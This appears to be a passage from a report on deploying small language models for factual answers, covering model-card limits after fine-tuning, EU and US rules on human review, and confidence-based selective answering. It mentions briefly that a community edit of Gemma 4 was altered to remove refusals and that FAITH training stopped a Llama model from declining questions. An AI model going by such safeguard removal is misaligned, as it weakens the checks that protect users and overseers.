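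A reader who finds such a condition can arrange the review, choose another model, or ask the supplier to confirm in writing that the planned use is acceptable. Treating the condition as a formality after a successful trial is risky because the supplier may know about failures that a short trial didn't reveal.

### What happens to the limits after more fine-tuning

When someone fine-tunes a model again, the old card no longer describes it exactly. The new developer can copy the limits from the old card, leave them out or measure them again.

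Google measured many of them again for MedGemma. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for MedGemma and for the Gemma 3 model of the same size.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, medical exam questions | 50.7 | 64.4 |
| MedMCQA, medical entrance exam questions | 45.4 | 55.7 |
| PubMedQA, questions about research papers | 68.4 | 73.4 |
| MedXpertQA, expert-level questions (text only) | 11.6 | 14.2 |
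| AfriMed-QA, African medical questions | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| EHRQA, questions about patient records | 70.9 | 67.6 |

Google states that MedGemma outperforms the base model on every text-only health benchmark, but it lists EHRQA, where MedGemma scored 3.3 points lower, under a separate heading for medical records. That result deserves more attention than its position suggests, because EHRQA is the closest of these tests to a common grounded task, in which staff ask about a record they supply. The test set has 200 questions on each of 19 invented patients, so the fall amounts to about 125 more wrong answers in 3,800. A fall that large would be unlikely to happen by chance if the questions were independent, but with only 19 patients they aren't, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The gain on AfriMed-QA is much weaker evidence, because its test set has only 25 questions, of which MedGemma got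 13 right and Gemma 3 got 12.

Google also added limits specific to the new model. It has not evaluated MedGemma in multi-turn conversations, and it warns that the medical training may have made the model more sensitive to the exact prompt than Gemma 3. The warning is serious because Gemma 3 4B was already very sensitive to the prompt in Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit. Google adds that the model may have seen related medical material in training, which would inflate its scores, and advises developers to test it on non-public data.

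All the benchmark scores in MedGemma's card come from medical tests. They can't show whether the medical training damaged the model's knowledge of other subjects, or whether the model now answers questions it would have declined before. A hospital that also wants to use it for questions about employment rules would need to run the before-and-after test described earlier.

ServiceNow's model cards leave out the models' limits. The card for the 8-billion-parameter model links to the underlying Llama model and lists precision, recall and correctness among its metrics, but gives no scores for either version. Further training can make published results for Llama 3.1 useless as a substitute. In tests by Amatya and colleagues, for example, FAITH stopped a Llama 3.1 model from declining questions. The Humains-Junior card also omits the call for human oversight that appears in its developer's own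 paper.

Repeating the old card is often harmless when the model has not changed. Ollama, which packages models so that people can run them at home, hosts a version of Phi-4-mini whose page includes Microsoft's warning about factual knowledge. A third-party package for running and fine-tuning MedGemma has a page on Hugging Face that repeats Google's call for independent verification. That warning still suits a model fine-tuned with the package, but the benchmark scores no longer describe it.

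The model card for a community edit of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, hosted by FriendliAI, shows more clearly than most which figures belong to which model. The edit's maker altered the model to remove refusals, reran a small set of benchmarks, and reproduced Google's card below a note that Google's figures refer to the original model. The new tests cover common sense and emotional understanding, so the edit's effect on factual accuracy remains unknown.

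### How often developers document risks

The cards above come mostly from large companies with staff to write them. In *Responsible AI in the OSS* (2025), Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues studied the cards that other developers write. From the 700,072 projects that Hugging Face hosted in June 2024, they identified 456,545 models that were ready to use. About 15.9% had an evaluation in their card, and 2.2% had anything about risks or limitations. Earlier studies had found more risk documentation, partly because some software fills in the template automatically. Chakraborti and colleagues removed placeholder text such as "More information needed" before they counted.

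The researchers then looked more closely at about 7,000 models whose size and training data were public. (The number is 7,902 in the abstract but 7,092 in the text and tables.) In this group, 23.2% of the cards had an evaluation and 7.9% described risks. Developers who reported an evaluation were much more likely to describe risks too, even after the researchers allowed for differences in size, popularity, team size and other features.

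The paper's figure of 149.2% is an increase in odds, which is easy to misread as an increase in probability. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and this increase multiplies them by about 2.5. If 6% of the models without an evaluation have documented risks, their odds are 0.06/0.94, or 0.064. Multiplying by 2.5 gives odds of 0.16, or a probability of about 14%. These two percentages fit the overall figure of 7.9%, although they ignore the other features in the analysis. Even among models with an evaluation, roughly six in seven cards probably contained nothing about risks.

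The relationship was reversed among models ranked by test scores. Chakraborti and colleagues examined 789 models from the first Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face ranking that averaged six tests, including TruthfulQA. Each standard deviation increase in a model's score was associated with 53.4% lower odds of having documented risks. From the group's overall rate of 8.7%, that would be a drop to about 4%. The researchers suggest that a high rank may lead developers to assume their model is sound and needs no further testing for risks. Developers may also worry that publishing weaknesses will lose them users, which would fit with how gpt-oss-20b looks worse when compared with Gemma 4.

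The leaderboard result rests on fewer than 70 models with any documented risks, so its exact size is uncertain. The study also measured only whether a developer had filled in the section, so a single line about biased language would count even if the card included nothing about factual errors. The sample excluded most of the well-known small models because it required public training data. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a high rank as a sign that someone has looked for the model's weak points. A model's subject made little difference either, and medical models were no more likely than others to come with a description of their risks.

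A complete document can still be of limited use. AIAL's audit *Gemma 4* (August 2026) scores Google's public summary of Gemma 4's training data, a separate document from the model card. Two of the parts AIAL assessed scored 89 and 73 out of 100 for transparency but only 66 and 55 for usefulness.

### Why developers leave the testing to others

Developers cannot know who will use their models or with what prompts and documents, so they have a good argument for leaving error rates in particular uses out of their model cards. OpenAI calls its gpt-oss document a model card instead of a system card because other people will build the systems around the model, and it expects them to make their own decisions about safeguards. Microsoft has not evaluated Phi-4-mini for every purpose and tells developers to test accuracy themselves, particularly in high-risk situations. A single error rate for "legal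 questions" would be wrong for most law firms, and some might rely on it instead of testing.

This argument works for errors that depend on the application. It is less convincing for limits of the model itself, such as how many common facts it has stored or how readily it declines to answer. A developer can measure these once with a few thousand short questions, so that thousands of users don't each have to. Some developers publish such results even when they are unflattering. The card for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, gives it a SimpleQA score of 3.0, down from 7.6 for its predecessor, according to a copy on Hugging Face. The counts of right, wrong and declined answers would be more useful than the single score, and publishing them would take no extra work.

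The argument is weakest for ServiceNow. Its models run inside its own platform on tasks it chose, such as summarising support cases. For the 12-billion-parameter model, it used automated and human evaluation, measured hallucination, and used real customer examples to test how well the model builds workflows. So it has results for uses close to its buyers' own, and a buyer considering unchecked use should ask to see them.

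## Establishing when law or guidance requires a person to check

In its model card, ServiceNow tells users to review the model's suggestions. Laws, contracts and professional guidance can also require a person to check a model's answers. An authority or a court can enforce a law against anyone it covers. A contract term binds whoever accepted it, and breaking it can mean losing access to the model. Advice binds nobody directly, although a court may use it to judge whether a professional took reasonable care.

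The rules below depend on what people use the answers for, and none sets an error rate at which checking becomes unnecessary. A team therefore can't tell from its test results alone whether law or guidance requires a reviewer.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider of an AI system, who develops it or puts it on the market under their own name, from the deployer, who uses it in their work. Both have human oversight duties only for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, most AI systems pose little or no risk.

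A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. Or its purpose may appear in Annex III. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists these purposes in full, including marking students' work, filtering job applications, scoring people's credit, deciding on public benefits, sorting emergency calls and helping judges interpret the law.

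Article 14 covers the design of a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it is working badly;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
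- stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where two people must normally verify each match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The Act doesn't expressly forbid using these systems' outputs unchecked. But when an answer takes effect immediately and is hard to undo, effective oversight probably means reviewing it first, because an overseer can hardly override an answer that someone has already relied on.

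Article 26, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior clerk who isn't allowed to reject the system's output doesn't meet this standard. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them.

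Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions call for a person to review every answer, the review becomes a legal duty, even though Article 14 doesn't mention it. Deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

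The delay is partly due to late technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. By October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Anyone designing a review process now has to work from the wording of Article 14.

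### Factual answers inside a high-risk decision

The provider's intended purpose largely determines whether a system is high-risk. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists instructions, sales material and technical documents among the evidence for that purpose. A provider that advertises a tool for sorting job applicants can't avoid the classification by disclaiming that use in the small print.

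Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system's high-risk status either, according to draft European Commission guidelines described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May (*Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). A reviewer doesn't change what the system is for, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The guidelines are not binding, and the final version may differ.

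However, Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a person's assessment. The exemption never applies to profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things about someone, such as their health, finances or reliability.

For factual tasks, the most useful examples are on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, which covers tools for officials who decide on benefits.

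| Tool | Status in the examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers factual questions about an applicant, such as their age | Exempt | It only supplies existing facts, and the official must review them |
| Chatbot that answers legal questions about an applicant's case | High-risk | Its answers materially influence the decision |
| Summaries of medical reports | Exempt | The official must review the relevant information in the reports |
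| Flags for possible fraud, which an official then investigates | High-risk | A flag can delay or suspend a claim |
| Choice of the office that will handle a claim | Not on the list | It doesn't assess the claim |

The first and third rows are typical of the grounded tasks that small models handle best. Both exemptions depend partly on a person checking the information. If an authority removed that check to save time, it would weaken its argument for the exemption, and the tool could become high-risk.

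This seems to conflict with the principle that human involvement doesn't affect classification. The likely explanation is that the task has to be narrow to begin with, and the official's review helps to show that it stays narrow. Having a reviewer can't exempt a tool that recommends who should receive a benefit.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018, so it matters more than the AI Act for now. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) describes it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person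 can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

Article 22 still applies if a human reviewer approves everything. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, a language model's assessment of a person could count as an automated decision, even if an official signs the decision letter.

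Article 22 doesn't apply to most factual answers, such as an explanation of how to claim a tax allowance, because they aren't decisions about a person. A wrong answer could still cost the person asking money, but other laws deal with that.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in a separate reform package. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the change, and the GDPR amendments had not become law by August 2026.

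### American rules for particular decisions

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14. Its rules cover particular decisions, most of them in health care.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the person must do | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rule for Medicare Advantage (private plans for older and disabled people) | A plan expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary | A physician or other professional with suitable expertise reviews the decision before the plan issues it | 2024, in its current form |
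| California, SB 1120 | A health insurer denies, delays or changes care on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed physician or other competent health professional makes the decision | January 2025 |
| California, AB 3030 | A clinic sends a patient clinical information written by generative AI | A licensed provider reads and reviews it, or the clinic adds a disclaimer and explains how to reach a person | January 2025 |
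| Illinois, HB 1806 | A therapist uses AI to write therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans | A licensed professional reviews and approves them | August 2025 |
| Texas, SB 1188 | A health practitioner uses AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | The practitioner reviews the records that the AI created | September 2025 |

Most of these rules allow people to use the technology as an aid. Under SB 1120, for instance, an insurer may use a model to find the relevant pages in a patient's file, but not to refuse treatment. AB 3030 is the only rule in the table that allows unchecked answers, as long as the patient is told.

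California's privacy regulations on automated decisions apply from January 2027 to lending, housing, education, employment and health care. They don't require a person to make the decision, but a business that replaces human decision-making with software must give notice and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. These duties don't apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This is close to the European standard for meaningful review.

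State law is changing quickly. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that included a right to appeal some automated decisions to a person, then postponed it while lawmakers worked on a replacement. A December 2025 federal executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, though an order can't repeal them. A company should confirm the current text of the law in each state where it has users.

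The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to test these systems before use, monitor them, train their operators, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum doesn't bind private companies or give the public a right to sue.

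### Professional and official advice

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) covers lawyers' use of generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules of conduct that nearly every state has adopted in some form as binding rules. It says that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. For court filings, the lawyer must check the cited cases and correct any errors. Several courts have fined lawyers for submitting invented cases.

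For other work, the opinion allows something close to sampling. A lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts need not read every contract if they have already checked its summaries of a smaller set against the documents and found the summaries accurate. Of all the guidance described here, this is the clearest support for relying on a measured error rate. However, the lawyer remains responsible for the advice, and a test on short leases is weak evidence of a tool's accuracy on loan agreements.

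Under a 2016 US law, software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this law in its guidance on clinical decision support. A January 2026 revision made the guidance more lenient about tools that offer a single recommendation, but the FDA can't remove the independent review condition, because Congress wrote it into the law.

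That condition probably favours grounded tasks, because a doctor can check a passage that the model quotes from a treatment guideline. The only evidence for a closed-book answer is the model's own explanation, which may be invented.

In January 2024, the World Health Organization published non-binding guidance on large multimodal models in health for governments, developers and health providers. The WHO warns that professionals may overlook a model's errors because they trust it too much, and repeats its earlier principle that people should remain in control of medical decisions. It also recommends independent audits after release for models in wide use.

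*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary and covers every industry. It calls hallucination "confabulation" and suggests verifying the sources and citations in a system's answers before launch and while the system is in use. It doesn't require a person to approve each answer. Following the profile gives an organisation evidence of a careful process but does not exempt it from any law.

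### Hosted models and open-weight licences

Companies that run a model on their own servers can set conditions for its users and cut off anyone who breaks them. Some of these conditions require a qualified person to check the output. Developers of open-weight models have less control once someone downloads the model, and many of their licences don't require this check.

| Model | Terms | Condition about human review |
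|---|---|---|
| Claude, hosted by Anthropic | Usage policy of September 2025 | In consumer-facing uses such as law, health care, insurance and finance, a qualified professional must review advice or decisions before they are final |
| OpenAI's hosted models | Usage policies of October 2025 | Tailored advice that requires a licence needs a licensed professional's involvement, and high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas need human review |
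| Gemma 3, open weights | Google's terms and prohibited use policy | No review of answers, but a ban on automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being in areas such as finance, law and health care |
| Llama 3.1, open weights | Meta's licence and acceptable use policy | None, but a ban on unlicensed professional practice |
| gpt-oss-20b, open weights | Apache 2.0 and a short usage policy | None, beyond following the law |
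| Phi-4-mini, open weights | MIT licence | None |

The same company can therefore apply different conditions to different models. Someone who uses an OpenAI hosted model for personalised legal advice must involve a lawyer, while OpenAI's terms for gpt-oss-20b don't mention one. The gpt-oss-20b terms are looser mainly because standard open-source licences don't restrict what people use the software for. The model's poor SimpleQA results show that looser terms don't mean it is safer.

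Moving from a hosted model to a small open one can therefore remove a contractual duty to check answers, but it doesn't affect legal duties. A Texas doctor must review AI-written records whichever model wrote them. Contracts can also add conditions later. Someone who rents an open model from a hosting company accepts that company's terms, and a hospital or insurer may require human review in its contract with a supplier. Google and Meta require anyone who distributes a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1 to pass on their restrictions.

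### Model size and the duties of fine-tuners

None of these duties to check depends on the number of parameters. A 1-billion-parameter model used to decide who receives housing benefit is subject to the same oversight rules as a model a thousand times larger. The AI Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules, according to the text of Article 2(12) in a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

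A separate set of duties applies to developers of general-purpose models, and a model's size indirectly affects whether it falls into that category. These duties concern technical documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, and do not require anyone to review answers. Under European Commission guidelines issued in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ calculations. Some small models fall below that threshold.

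Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on these duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Small-scale fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. Humains.com trained its model on 300 million tokens, and Microsoft had trained the base model on about 3.4 trillion. When the number of parameters stays the same, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens:

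300 million / 3.4 trillion ≈ 0.009%

The threshold is about 33%, so Humains.com would have needed nearly 4,000 times as much training to reach it.

Becoming the provider of a high-risk system is much easier, and providers must design such systems for human oversight. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats fine-tuners as a separate group in the chain of duties. The simplest of several ways for a fine-tuner to become a provider is to build a high-risk system from a downloaded model and put it into use under their own name. This applies even if the system is only for their own staff, in which case they are both provider and deployer.

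A company that starts from someone else's finished system can also become its provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens if it:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

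Fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification only if the original safety assessment didn't plan for the change and the change either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. Teaching a model a company's vocabulary may not qualify. Training that stops a model from declining questions, as FAITH did in the tests by Amatya and colleagues, is more likely to qualify, because it could make the system less accurate and its errors harder to notice.

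The 2026 Omnibus now requires the original provider to tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes and to give it technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Without that help, a fine-tuner may struggle to show that the system complies, so it should look for such a statement before starting work.

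The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with whoever supplies the underlying model, covering the information and help the provider needs. The Act exempts suppliers of free, open-source components unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how the requirement will work when a company downloads a model without contacting its developer.

### A shop's product assistant

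Suppose a furniture shop fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter model to answer customers' questions about its products. Annex III does not list this purpose, and the model makes no decisions about people, so neither Article 14 nor Article 22 requires anyone to check its answers. The American rules above don't require it either. Nor do the hosted-model policies in the table, because product information is not professional advice.

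In the EU, customers must be told that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the business federation FEDIL (2026). The European Commission published guidelines on these transparency rules in July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect. For systems that were on the market before August, they have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

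The shop can therefore use the assistant without a person checking its answers, but it remains responsible for what the assistant tells people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for what its website chatbot said, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The award was about 800 Canadian dollars, but the same mistake repeated to thousands of customers would cost much more.

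Adding a function could change the result. In the European Commission's examples, an assistant that explains the form for a store credit card is not high-risk, but a system that assesses the applicant's creditworthiness is. If the shop added credit assessment, it would need trained overseers from December 2027, and Article 22 would already apply to automatic refusals.

### A tool that drafts answers for a clinician

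A clinic wants a small model to read patients' messages and draft replies for a doctor to send. If the drafts cover only appointments and opening hours, the clinic's legal position is much the same as the shop's. If they suggest a diagnosis or a change of medication, medical device law probably applies.

In the EU, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside assessment under the Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since 2021. Software that needs this assessment is also high-risk under the AI Act, and oversight duties apply to it from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly, but it did not move medical devices.

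In the US, a 2016 exemption from device regulation can cover the tool only if the doctor can review the basis for each recommendation, so the tool should show the part of the record or guideline it used. Texas requires the doctor to review the records the tool creates. In California, the clinic could legally send some AI-written messages without anyone reading them first, if they include a disclaimer. But the 2016 exemption covers only software that supports health professionals, so a tool that gives treatment advice directly to patients could need FDA authorisation. If the clinic uses a hosted model, the contract may also require a professional to check its output.

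The clinic should therefore have a clinician read every draft with medical content before it goes out. Even in places where no statute requires this, the doctor's professional responsibility for the advice does. The reviewer also needs enough time and access to the source. A doctor who gets 20 seconds per draft and never sees the source can't independently review the basis for a recommendation. Even a careful reviewer would miss some errors.

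### A system that ranks benefit claims

A city receives 1,000 applications for housing support each month, but its staff can process only 300. It fine-tunes a small model to rank the applications by urgency, and an official decides each one. The city argues that the model makes no decisions.

This argument fails under the AI Act. The European Commission gives ranking applications for social housing and income support as an example of high-risk use, because the order affects who gets help and when. The exemption for narrow tasks doesn't apply either, because ranking people by their finances and circumstances is profiling. Since the city built the system for its own use, it is both provider and deployer. It has to design the human oversight, assign trained staff to it, tell applicants about the system and register it in an EU database.

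If the city launches the system after 2 December 2027, the duties apply from the first day. If it launches earlier, the city has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the design after December 2027. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, but a small update might not.

Article 22 of the GDPR may already apply. The 700 applicants at the bottom of the list have to wait even though no official has looked at their claims. A month's delay could well be a significant effect for someone about to lose their home, and the SCHUFA ruling suggests that a ranking can count as a decision if officials follow it closely. National law may authorise such a system but must provide safeguards.

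The city therefore can't leave the ranking unchecked, even if an official decides the top 300 claims. The most harmful errors occur when the model ranks urgent claims near the bottom. Someone with the authority to move claims up needs to read at least some of the low-ranked ones, and applicants need a way to ask for a person to review their case.

A US federal agency would reach a similar result under M-25-21, which lists decisions about federal benefits among the uses presumed to be high-impact. For state-run food assistance, federal law also requires public employees hired on merit to certify who is eligible.

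In the EU, only the GDPR is likely to require a private health insurer to have a person check, because the European Commission's examples leave the handling of health insurance claims outside the high-risk list. In California, a licensed professional must make any decision to deny or delay care as medically unnecessary, so an insurer there couldn't delay treatment on those grounds because of a low ranking alone.

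## Deciding which answers to withhold, verify by machine or send to a person

A team can release some answers unread, withhold others and send the rest to a reviewer, unless a law, contract or professional duty requires a person to read every answer. To sort the answers, the team needs a signal that tends to differ between right and wrong ones. The signal can come from the model itself, a verifier or a vote among several models.

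### Answering only above a threshold

In selective answering, the system releases only answers whose confidence is above a threshold. In the invented example below, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and its confidence is a fairly good guide to which answers are wrong.

| Answers released, most confident first | Wrong | Error rate | Score if a wrong answer costs 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
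| 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 180 |
| 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 320 |
| 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 400 |
| 800 | 45 | 5.6% | 350 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 0 |

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at 10%. Testers often compare confidence signals by the area under this curve, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) explains, and a smaller area is better.

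The last column uses the penalty for a required confidence of 90%, where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 9. The score peaks at 600 answers. Of the next 200 answers, 25 are wrong, or 12.5%, which is above the 10% at which answering breaks even. The overall error rate hides this, because it is still only 5.6% with 800 answers released. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a formula for the same score that needs only the coverage, the error rate and the required confidence t:

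average value per question = coverage × (1 − error rate − t)

For 600 answers, this is 0.6 × (1 − 0.033 − 0.9) = 0.04, equivalent to the table's 400 points on a smaller scale.

### Confidence signals in small models

Several signals can supply the ranking:

- **Token probability** is how probable the model found the words it wrote, averaged over the answer. It costs almost nothing to compute.
- **Agreement between samples** is the share of replies that match when the model answers the same question several times with some randomness.
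- **Semantic entropy** groups those replies by meaning and measures how spread out they are. If group c contains a share q_c of the replies, the entropy is −Σ q_c log₂ q_c. Five matching replies give 0 bits and five different ones give 2.32.
- **A correctness probe** is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. It needs labelled examples.
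- **Self-verification** means giving the model its own answer and asking whether it is right.
- **Stated confidence** is a number the model writes next to its answer.

A common measure of these signals is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks riskier than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) measured AUROC for four small models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

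| Model | Token probability | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Entropy and probe combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Token probability was useless for Gemma and the weakest signal for two of the other models. Semantic entropy did much better but required ten extra replies per question. The probe needs no extra replies, so it is the best low-compute option for a team that has labelled answers. Phillips and colleagues trained it on 700 labelled answers for each model and data set. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

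On average, every signal was weakest on the medical exam questions, the hardest set. Semantic entropy averaged 0.83 on trivia, 0.76 on biomedical research questions and 0.70 on the exam questions. Phillips and colleagues recommend combining semantic entropy with the probe, but in their own results the combination averaged slightly lower than semantic entropy alone on both medical sets, at 0.74 and 0.69.

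Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently. Qwen3 4B gave the same wrong answer every time to many trivia questions, so these answers had an entropy of zero, like many of its right ones. The probe could still separate some of these wrong answers from the right ones.

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested even smaller models, with 360 million to 1 billion parameters, and sent questions with high semantic entropy to a larger model. The smallest model's accuracy rose by 26 points on average with Phi-3.5-mini as the larger model. Gemma 3 1B's accuracy fell by 3 points because its wrong answers were so consistent that it rarely passed questions on.

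These gains are weak evidence for the signal. Some results rest on only 20 questions, and Mudgal gives no accuracy for sending every question to the larger model, which might have done better. The scoring also looks faulty, since one model got 0% on a test with two possible answers per question. Mudgal also reports that token probabilities carry no information at this model size, but this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. A model that gives one answer a probability above 99.9% would almost never change it over five attempts, yet one such model answered D, A, B, D and C.

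A model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect but usually the worst. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 trivia questions and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, the models gave 91.7% of their answers a confidence of 95 or more, although five of them got only 59% to 76% right. Withholding answers rated below 95 would therefore remove only about 8% of them.

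When Cacioli asked for one of ten verbal categories instead, those five models' accuracy fell below 5%. The prompt told them to classify their confidence without explanation, so they probably left out the answer. Both prompts were minimal, and a more detailed one might work better. The models tended to give slightly lower confidence on harder questions, so they have some information about difficulty that the stated number mostly doesn't reflect.

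A larger model's stated confidence isn't necessarily much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested this on a broad multiple-choice exam and found an AUROC of 0.50, equal to chance, for Gemma 3 1B and only 0.57 for the 27-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, reached 0.77.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer 46% of science questions with a 10% error rate when it used self-verification, which means judging whether its own answers were correct. With average token probability as the signal, it could answer less than 1% at that error rate. A 1.5-billion-parameter version could answer about 10% using self-verification. On TruthfulQA, self-verification helped the larger model much less, and the total probability of the answer was a better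 signal.

An uncertainty signal can also work on one kind of task and fail on another. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that ranked best on two grounded tests and worst on closed-book trivia. Another option is to train the model to decline. *Laboratory-Scale AI* (Wolfe, Slaughter and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score to 0.99 out of 1 on a test of declining questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. That result is little evidence that a model can recognise gaps in its own memory.

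Ranking answers well by confidence doesn't guarantee a chosen error rate. Phillips and colleagues set each threshold on about 150 labelled questions, taking the loosest one that met the target, then measured the error rate on new questions. With targets between 5% and 30%, Ministral 8B missed the target on biomedical questions by an average of 19 percentage points with token probability as the signal and 7 with semantic entropy. Small samples explain part of this. If 75 answers pass the threshold and 4 are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could be from 2% to 13%. Choosing the loosest threshold that meets the target also favours thresholds that met it by luck.

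### Conformal factuality

Long answers often mix right and wrong claims, so withholding the whole answer wastes much of it. Conformal factuality deletes the doubtful claims and gives a statistical guarantee about the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed the method, which works like this:

1. Collect n answers to typical questions, split them into claims, have people label each claim, and give each one a confidence score.
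2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which every claim that survives is right.
3. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the team will accept.
4. In new answers, delete every claim that scores below this threshold.

With 99 labelled answers and α = 10%, the method uses the 90th-lowest threshold. A new answer's own lowest safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the others, so the chance that it is no higher than the 90th is at least 90%. When it is no higher, every surviving claim is right.

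Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of GPT-4 biographies with no wrong claims from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims. On a set of short search questions, the share of answers with no wrong claims rose from 78% to 93%.

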